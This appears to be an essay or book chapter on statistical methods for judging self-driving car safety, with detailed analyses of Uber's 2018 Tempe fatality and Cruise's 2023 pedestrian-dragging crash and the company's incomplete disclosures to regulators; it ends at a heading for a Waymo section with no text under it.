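However dangerous the faulty car may be, the fleet has at least a 95% chance of a clean second year. This bound comes from *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts. As Zhao and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some limit. It then uses whichever full set of probabilities consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

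Bishop and colleagues call the distance for which the required confidence holds the *confidence horizon*. If the engineers are 92% sure at the start and require 95% confidence, the horizon is about five times the distance already driven. A growing fleet covers that distance sooner. If new cars join at a constant rate, a year without incident justifies the required confidence for only about another year and a half. In another example, the factory quadruples its output after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

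The method can also set the pace for a test fleet. In an example with 80% initial confidence and a required 90% chance of no mishap, each stretch of driving without a mishap supports three times as much further driving. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, then nine cars do. The fleet has now driven 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

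The weak point is the engineers' initial confidence. To be 95% sure of a clean record over a hundred times the distance driven so far, they must start out about 95% sure. A strong prior belief also reduces the mileage needed to demonstrate safety. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles falls to 69 million if the engineers start out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. But people have been badly wrong about how safe a system is. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

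Unlisted hazards make this worse, because a team that has never thought of a person under the car will be more confident than one that has. The calculation is conservative about everything except that confidence, which it takes as an input. Before the fleet has a record, the guaranteed chance of a clean first year is only 82%, so if 95% is the standard, the company needs some other protection for the public at the start.

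Bishop and colleagues consider their method well suited to vehicles with a simple task in a controlled place, such as a mine, and to the early months of a car on public roads. They acknowledge that even an acceptably safe car will eventually have a mishap, after which the calculation in this form provides no confidence.

### When the car or the city changes

Each method uses the past to predict the future, so changes affect all of them, though in different ways.

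| | Surprise rate and N₁/n | Miles without harm | Confidence from early operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The surroundings change** | The rate should rise, which is a warning in itself | The total keeps growing and hides the change | Old driving counts only if the new conditions are probably no worse |
| **The software changes** | The list of situations survives, but the car may handle them differently | The count restarts unless the new version is at least as safe | The new version must probably be at least as safe |
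| **A fix fails** | The old type returns, if people still log it | The failure appears only when it does harm | One mishap ends the calculation |
| **Severity differs** | A trivial surprise counts as much as a deadly one | Each kind of harm needs its own count | The result covers only what the company defined as a mishap |

Software updates cause the sharpest disagreement. In the 2025 exchange, Chambers, a systems engineer, argued that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is a bad firewall rule that took down much of the internet in July 2019. Koopman wrote more cautiously that every update *potentially* invalidates earlier experience. Koopman's wording is better, since most changes don't have such effects.

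Assessors can now give old evidence partial credit when a product's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer in the same city with the same software. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure count as about 120 summer ones.

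This is a sensible compromise between counting all the old evidence and discarding it. But the 14% and 9% include only difficulties that somebody has recognised. Summer may have less rain and darkness but more street festivals, and if nobody has recognised festivals as a hazard, they won't affect the comparison. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work.

An imperfect fix matters less if people notice when it fails. Suppose one fix in ten fails. In the short-list world, about ten hazard types remain after the first round of repairs, and each will turn up again within a million km on average, so engineers can try again. In the long-list world, a failed fix may go unnoticed for a billion km. A fix may also create a new hazard. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems may make the risk go up and down without clear improvement. Waymo's software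 repair for passing stopped school buses did not hold, which shows that a fix can fail even in a well-known situation.

The most serious problem with the surprise rate is that it ignores severity. Braking for a plastic bag and driving over a person could each count as one surprise. A company can run the estimate separately for dangerous surprises, but then it has much less data. If 5 of the 50 surprises could have injured someone, and 4 of those were of types seen once, the fleet would meet a new dangerous type every 50,000 km, or four times a day if it drives 200,000 km daily. But with n = 5, the error bound is 45 percentage points, so the result is little more than a guess.

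Companies that don't record the kind of failure at all are worse off. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that allows or blocks planned manoeuvres. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. An invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. If the log gives only the total of four failures, the assessor has to allow for different mixes of the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious attempt at this can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

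### Kodiak's risk assessment

Companies are already using statistics of this kind to argue for release. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its approach in Smith, *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, an article on its website. For each driving scenario, the company estimates how often a truck will encounter it, how likely a collision would then be, and how severe. It compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers. According to Smith, poorly tested scenarios raise the estimated risk. This is a good rule, since an untested scenario may look the same as a safe one in a simple list of hazards.

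But a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to such a sum. To find missing scenarios, Kodiak uses a program, BreakPoint, that adds realistic errors to the signals passing through the driving software and searches for combinations that lead to a simulated collision. BreakPoint found that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Smith writes that the program found this in minutes, and that a truck would have had to drive tens of thousands of real miles to encounter it once.

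That is a considerable saving, but a large fleet drives tens of thousands of miles in a day, so the example is little evidence about the far end of a heavy tail. Smith claims that the two tools systematically shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, but doesn't report how many BreakPoint has found, how many were new, or whether the rate is falling. Outsiders could begin to judge the claim with those figures. Even then, they would have to interpret N₁/n carefully, because BreakPoint directs its search towards collisions, so the rate at which it encounters each type changes during the search.

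A company could use a surprise rate from ordinary driving to fill the gap in the sum. Suppose again that a fleet meets a new type of surprise every 10,000 km, and that one new type in 1,000 (an invented figure) injures somebody on first appearance. Unlisted hazards would then cause one injury per 10 million km. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause a reported injury about every 2 million km, so unlisted hazards alone would cause injuries at about a fifth of the human rate. The one-in-1,000 figure is uncertain because engineers can estimate it only from surprises they have already had, and the rarer ones may be more dangerous.

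### How many, but not which

A number available before release can therefore reflect unlisted hazards as a total. Like a maturity rating, though, it doesn't identify them, so engineers couldn't use it to decide what to fix.

The surprise rate can limit how fast a company expands its fleet. If a fleet meets a new type of hazard every 10,000 km and the engineers can properly investigate two a day, the fleet should drive no more than 20,000 km a day, which is 100 cars at 200 km each. A thousand cars would meet 20 new types a day, and the backlog would grow by 18 a day while the cars kept driving.

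## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

Counting surprises helps only if the software's designers learn what test drivers see on the road. Uber's test drivers in Tempe, Arizona, routinely saw people crossing the street outside crosswalks, but the designers had not accounted for this. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

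The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software. It was driving itself round a test route, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

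### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit. About six seconds before the impact, the safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 m) ahead |
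| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | The laser sensor detected her too |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | No reaction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction |
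| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her was no longer possible, and the software held back braking for one second. The driver looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

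The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Other accounts differ on whether and when the system alerted the driver. In May 2018, Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report, which stated that the system was not designed to alert her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting her while it delayed braking. According to the final report, the alert came only after that one-second delay, 0.2 seconds before impact.

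### How the omission became deadly

The software predicted an object's path from its track so far and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians had an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document by the agency's investigators, is therefore slightly too strong in stating that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

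Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her track and started again. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second needs about three seconds to cross one of that road's lanes, but the software rarely kept a track for nearly that long. It predicted that she would stay where she was just after reclassifying her, and that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist if the classification lasted a little longer. None of these predicted paths crossed the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

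Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they had the software wait one second before any hard braking. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact.

The one-second delay has attracted much of the attention, but another limit mattered at least as much. The software could increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² per second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was doing 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Had it begun to brake from a steady speed at that moment, it would have reached her after about 1.23 seconds, at roughly

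19.3 − ½ · 5 · 1.23² ≈ 15.5 m/s,

or 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the figure would have been about 23 mph, which is far more survivable. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but NTSB investigators also cite a track test in Britain, in which a standard car of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

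### A hazard that Uber taught its drivers

Mid-block crossing was a missed hazard, meaning one that a team overlooks although other people know it well. In this case, some of those people worked at Uber. The company's training course put new drivers on a closed track with motorised dummies and taught them to watch for jaywalkers. Several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. At the crash site, a decorative brick path ran across the central reservation, and four signs directed people to use the crosswalk. The signs would have been unnecessary if nobody crossed there.

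It is therefore doubtful that this was an unknown unknown. The software team may have known about jaywalkers and left them to the safety driver for now. The NTSB did not establish what the designers had considered, but it called the risk "anticipated" and found that Uber had not managed it adequately.

The crash also involved a new combination of two ordinary things, a pedestrian and a bicycle. A person walking beside a bicycle has some features of each, which may be why the system's classification kept changing. It would have been harder to foresee that the system would keep losing such a person's tracking history, but a single staged crossing with a bicycle, at night and away from a crosswalk, could have exposed the problem.

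### Could anyone have caught it before the crash?

A prompt list would very probably have included mid-block crossing, which belongs near the top of any list of pedestrian hazards. More than 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between intersections, according to a statement by Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman. But Uber could easily have answered that the safety driver deals with jaywalkers. UL 4600 doesn't cover whether safety drivers watch the road, so a company could have worked through the whole list and still sent out the same car with the same driver.

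The result of a maturity rating would have depended on whether it graded Uber's software or its organisation. The software that predicted pedestrians' movements is a model, so an assessor could have scored it on NASA's scale. Like the simulation that left out people under the car, it would have deserved a 0 for validation, but only an assessor who noticed that jaywalkers were missing would have given it that score. The organisation would have rated low even if nobody had thought of jaywalkers, because Uber's unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. That low rating would have been a good reason to keep the cars off public roads, but it would not have helped engineers repair the software.

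A rating based on the driving record would have been misleading. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full loop of 11.2 miles, the fleet had covered 560,000 miles without a death. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the clean record was almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

An outside reviewer with access to both the drivers' training course and the software's design would have had the best chance of catching the problem. Comparing the two would have shown that Uber trained drivers for an event its software did not expect. If told that the safety driver was the remedy, the reviewer could then have asked for footage from the camera that faced her. This takes more curiosity than checking whether claims connect to evidence. It also takes the power to insist, and Arizona required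 no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. Pennsylvania published guidance on testing four months after the crash, and its transport department asked all six applicants for more documents or explanations before granting a permit.

This judgment is made in hindsight, which makes one hazard on a long list look obvious. Still, the Tempe crash is weak evidence that only operation can reveal hazards, because people could have found this one by analysis, before testing on the road.

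### Warnings from the road

Little in Uber's earlier crash records suggested that a fatal crash was coming. The records list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passer-by damaged it while it was stationary. In another, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The software itself drove the car into an object only once, when it hit a bent post sticking out of a bicycle lane.

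The leading indicators were much worse. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones. Its rules required dismissal for using a phone while operating a car, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, and the company wanted to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

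The driver in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. If a second person had looked away as often, and independently of her, both would have been looking away at once about 12% of the time. A colleague would probably also have objected to her watching a television show.

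Uber's safety rested on the claim that an attentive person would take over. Uber could have tested this claim with the camera it already had in every car, by using the share of time that drivers looked away as a safety performance indicator. It treated the violations it found as misconduct by individuals, but they were also evidence that the claim was false. The NTSB points to decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and do worse the less often it fails.

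Shortly before the crash, someone at Uber reportedly raised broader concerns in an internal memo that criticised the self-driving programme's safety practices. *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, replies to a colleague's note about an Ars Technica article on the memo. This account is second-hand, and the NTSB's final report does not discuss the memo.

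### The Board's findings and other people's inferences

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB listed the missing requirement among its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have managed, rather than in the probable cause. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

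Landsberg wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The phrase "lax attitude" in IEEE Spectrum's headline is the magazine's own. Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, suggested that the road, which had a 45 mph limit and a place where pedestrians had crossed before, may have encouraged unsafe driving. The NTSB did not count the road's design among the causes, and its records for the previous ten years showed no pedestrian injuries there. After the crash, the city replaced the brick path with rocks.

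### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then it had fixed each of the faults described above. The software could now treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for any pedestrian, and it kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It no longer waited before braking, and it braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

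Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on the one case its engineers had studied most closely. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, though only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has far less need to brake hard for something distant and uncertain.

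Uber made broader changes to its organisation. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up an independent safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. In November 2018 it published a safety self-assessment, a voluntary report that describes a developer's approach to safety but falls short of a safety case. Uber also joined the panel behind UL 4600. In UL's announcement of the standard, Uber's Nat Beuse praised the standard's development process for allowing "rapid iteration and feedback". UL 4600 would not have applied to the Tempe tests because it does not cover road testing.

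The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. It asked Arizona to require applications from companies that test self-driving cars, including a plan for handling inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the applications. It also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require self-assessments and evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by then, while 62 held permits to test in California.

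Such a review would probably have done more to address problems with the safety driver than with the software. An official can ask how a company checks that its drivers are watching the road, and can recognise a bad answer. However, the NTSB conceded that it would be hard to devise a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings.

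## Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash in San Francisco, 2023

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was carrying paying passengers through San Francisco in cars that, unlike Uber's in Tempe, had nobody at the wheel. On the evening of 2 October, one of these cars, with nobody on board, ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then set off again and dragged her underneath it.

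Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed the reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined why the car behaved as it did. Koopman (2024) merges their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

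### How the car came to drag her

The woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of a junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan in the lane to its left were both accelerating towards her.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the software predicted or registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane | She would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating |
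| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane | Her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking | Neither she nor the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.8 | She landed 21.5 feet (6.6 m) in front of the Cruise car | It classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently |
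| −0.25 | The car was doing 19.1 mph | Something occupied the space ahead, so it steered right and braked |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then ran over her | A collision at the side of the car |
| 1.8 | The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on | It had not reached an acceptable stopping place |
| 3.8 | Her body held the car back and a front wheel spun | A loss of traction |
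| 5.8 | The car was still dragging her | The wheels had turned by different amounts, which called for a stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph | It had not recognised a person underneath |

Could the car have avoided hitting her? Exponent's summary states that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation in the body of the same report, by which braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. From 18.4 mph (8.23 m/s), stopping within 6.55 metres takes a deceleration of

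8.23² / (2 · 6.55) ≈ 5.2 m/s²,

or about 6.9 m/s² if the brakes need a fifth of a second to act. An ordinary car can manage either on a dry road, so Koopman's reading seems right for a computer with instant reactions. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

The dragging had a different cause, which was an error about where the car had hit the woman. The software worked out the location of a collision from the tracked positions of objects just before impact. The woman was so close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software did not accept that position because Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's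 edge. If either the map or the collision type had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. The check on the wheels ended the dragging. Without it, the car could have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 m). Engineers had presumably written that check for mechanical trouble, but it worked here because it monitored the car's motion and didn't depend on a list of things that might interfere.

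Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was harm of the kind ISO 21448 covers.

### The claim behind the pullover

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. In many cases this meant pulling out of traffic, and in others staying put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

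The design thus rested on a claim that pulling over after a less serious collision lowers risk. The claim is sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, and it may even be true on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars have side collisions. If they all stay in the lane, other traffic hits two of them and injures one person each time. If they all pull over, those two injuries don't happen, but one car drags a person trapped underneath. Pulling over then halves the number of people hurt after the first collision, but causes a severe injury that a short wait could have prevented.

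The industry's terminology made the assumption harder to see. Engineers call the end state of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016. Koopman points out that it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may not be the lowest possible, and the definition doesn't cover a person the car has already hit.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, so the car would have had to wait only about three seconds after stopping. That wait might not have been enough, because the operators first reported a "minor collision". But if the car had stayed still, they would at least have had time to correct themselves.

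### Freak accident or missed hazard?

In messages that Quinn Emanuel collected, Cruise's staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The whole sequence was unlikely, but each part was foreseeable. People cross against signals, and drivers hit them, sometimes throwing them into the next lane. Cars run over people who are lying in the road. Laser sensors have blind spots close to the car's body, and maps contain errors.

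By this reasoning the crash was a new combination, like the road worker holding a stop sign, but it is better described as a missed hazard because it involved something ordinary drivers know to check. Most of the chain of events was unnecessary, since the danger needs only a person under the car and a car that moves. Koopman notes that the woman could have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the Cruise car. She might also have tripped. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

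Any explanation of why Cruise's engineers missed the hazard is an inference, because the published reports don't include the company's hazard analysis and both investigators left safety engineering out of their scope. The design sorted collisions by type and gave each type a response. An analyst checking side collisions would picture a person beside the car, where pulling away is fairly harmless, and one checking frontal collisions would find an emergency stop, which is also safe. An analyst would find the hazard only by asking what happens if the software confuses the two types.

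A maturity rating would have shown the problem only if the assessor had asked that question or staged the event with a dummy. Cruise's driving record looked reassuring. By its own account, this was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. The company later estimated that the same defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of meeting it at least once in five million miles was

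1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 5% to 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%,

so the defect would more likely than not have stayed hidden. It had been in the driverless software since October 2021.

### Warnings before October

Cruise's cars had caused problems for more than a year, most visibly by obstructing emergency crews. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports of robotaxi interference came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. These incidents delayed and distracted crews, though nobody showed conclusively that anyone was harmed as a result. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a firefighter once had to break a Cruise car's window to get it away from a scene. In August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which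 issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

These incidents were good evidence that Cruise had put driverless cars on the road too early, as Koopman concludes. He also argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. But most of the incidents were no help in anticipating this particular hazard. The car was dangerous on 2 October because it moved, which is a different problem from a stopped car blocking a fire engine.

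Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars could have encouraged designers to make them clear the lane quickly after a collision. The published investigations do not confirm this, but the incentive is plain. If he is right, field feedback about stranded cars strengthened the case for a manoeuvre that created a new hazard.

Two earlier events came closer. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser data. In October, the software again relied on a wrong position for something directly in front of the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes its investigation of the bus crash, but Cruise evidently did not apply the lesson to people at the bumper. In the other event, which Koopman and Widen list among intrusions on closed roads,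 a robotaxi dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street. This showed that a robotaxi could pull something along without stopping. An engineer could have asked what else might get caught under one, though this question is much easier to think of now.

According to Cruise's later recall filing, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had also been investigating unexpected hard braking by Cruise cars, which can cause rear-end collisions, since December 2022. NHTSA's separate investigation of pedestrian safety, opened after the dragging, cited two reported crashes and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Those reports concern how the cars approached pedestrians and contain little about what the cars would do after hitting one.

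### Six hours inside the company

Some people working for Cruise knew about the dragging almost at once. One remote operator later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. At the scene, a contractor found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. His photographs were in the company's database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had uploaded.

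The news reached the wider company at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, when the director of systems integrity worked it out from technical data and posted it in a channel with 77 members. Senior managers also knew by the end of a meeting that began at 6 a.m. Cruise had a written procedure for such emergencies, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Nobody interviewed the remote operators until the following week.

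Early that afternoon, engineers and safety staff suggested grounding the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". But a good overall record can hide a specific defect. If one in ten of the serious collisions in Cruise's later estimate were fatal (an invented share), the defect alone would cause between 0.1 and 1 death per 100 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 from all causes for human drivers.

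The fleet kept running for more than three weeks after the crash. If all 950 cars with the software had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered about 2.3 million miles in that time, and the chance of another such collision would have been between 2% and 20%. Cruise could have lowered that risk on the first day by making every car stay put after a collision, though this would have blocked some lanes.

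### What the authorities learned

Vogt and his colleagues were preoccupied with news reports that left out the Nissan. They decided to correct those reports by showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise's press officers kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of their team knew it had not.

Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and answer their questions. Its staff did not mention the dragging unless asked, although a deputy general counsel had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the first federal meeting.

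| Who | First briefing | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m.; the video kept cutting out | From the full video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | From another government agency; Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | 3 October, by telephone | From the full video on 19 October; the written answers mentioned only the pullover |
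| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | From watching the video repeatedly and asking |
| The public | Overnight, 2–3 October | From a city politician, in a Forbes article on 6 October |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably tried to play the whole recording but had connection trouble, and found no proof that anyone intended to deceive. The firm did not interview any regulators. Two people at Cruise recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and in one account the colleague said "we dodged a bullet".

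Whether or not it was deliberate, the omission prevented outside oversight of the hazard. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that morning for a previously arranged meeting about expanding the fleet in San Francisco. He would have had to judge that request without knowing that the cars could drive off with someone underneath. Other robotaxi companies had no reason to test their own cars for the same behaviour.

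NHTSA requires crash reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, drafted by a paralegal and approved by a senior lawyer, left out the dragging. In the second, a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. An analyst using those two reports to count new kinds of hazard would have filed this crash under ordinary collisions with pedestrians. Cruise first described the car pulling the woman forward in its third report, in November, after GM had pressed for it.

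The DMV found out because several agencies had seen the evidence and talked to one another. This safeguard is fragile and would have failed if the connection had also dropped at 3:30 p.m.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu, commenting on the firm's report, thinks the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. Both may be right, because habits that do little damage in an office application are dangerous when other people's safety depends on hearing bad news.

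### Suspension, recall and repair

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which had hindered the department in judging whether the cars were safe. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. It then recalled the software in all 950 cars, and the official notice, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), followed on 7 November.

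As the recall remedy, Cruise updated the software that detects collisions. It stated that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. That is a minimum requirement, and the claim has the same weakness as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. Cruise didn't explain in the recall notice whether the car can now detect a person underneath it, or whether it waits for a human after every collision. The DMV asked for more before it would consider lifting the suspension, including changes to Cruise's hazard analysis and evidence that they worked. Cruise returned to the road with supervised cars in May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

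The fines under discussion were small. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million for withholding details and had offered to pay $75,000, less than $80 for each recalled car. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

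### An indicator for a person under the car

The obvious safety performance indicator for this hazard counts how often a car moves with a person beneath it, with a threshold of zero. On public roads, it could not have given warning before the first victim, because every event it counts already involves a victim. It would also have needed a reliable way to detect a person under the car, which Cruise's car lacked.

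A better indicator starts from a stricter claim, close to a lesson Koopman draws from the crash: after hitting anything that isn't a vehicle, the car stays put until its software or a remote operator has established where that person or object is. The indicator counts every time a car moves without this being settled. The threshold is again zero, but the count now includes harmless events, such as a car that hits a traffic cone and pulls over with the cone wedged underneath. Suppose the fleet had 20 minor collisions of this kind and drove on blindly after a fifth of them (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one violation before anybody was hurt would be

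1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%.

A single test with a dummy under the bumper could have done the same before release.

Engineers could also have checked the collision type the software registered in every scrape with another car against the recordings. They would have found out early if the software often confused front and side collisions, but these comparisons would not have revealed an error that occurred only when a person was lying against the bumper.

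However, somebody has to write the stricter claim first. A team convinced that pulling over was the safe response, and criticized for blocking streets, might well have measured how quickly its cars cleared the lane after a collision. A car that set off again after a twentieth of a second would have scored very well on that indicator.

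## Waymo's school buses and power cut, 2025 and 2026

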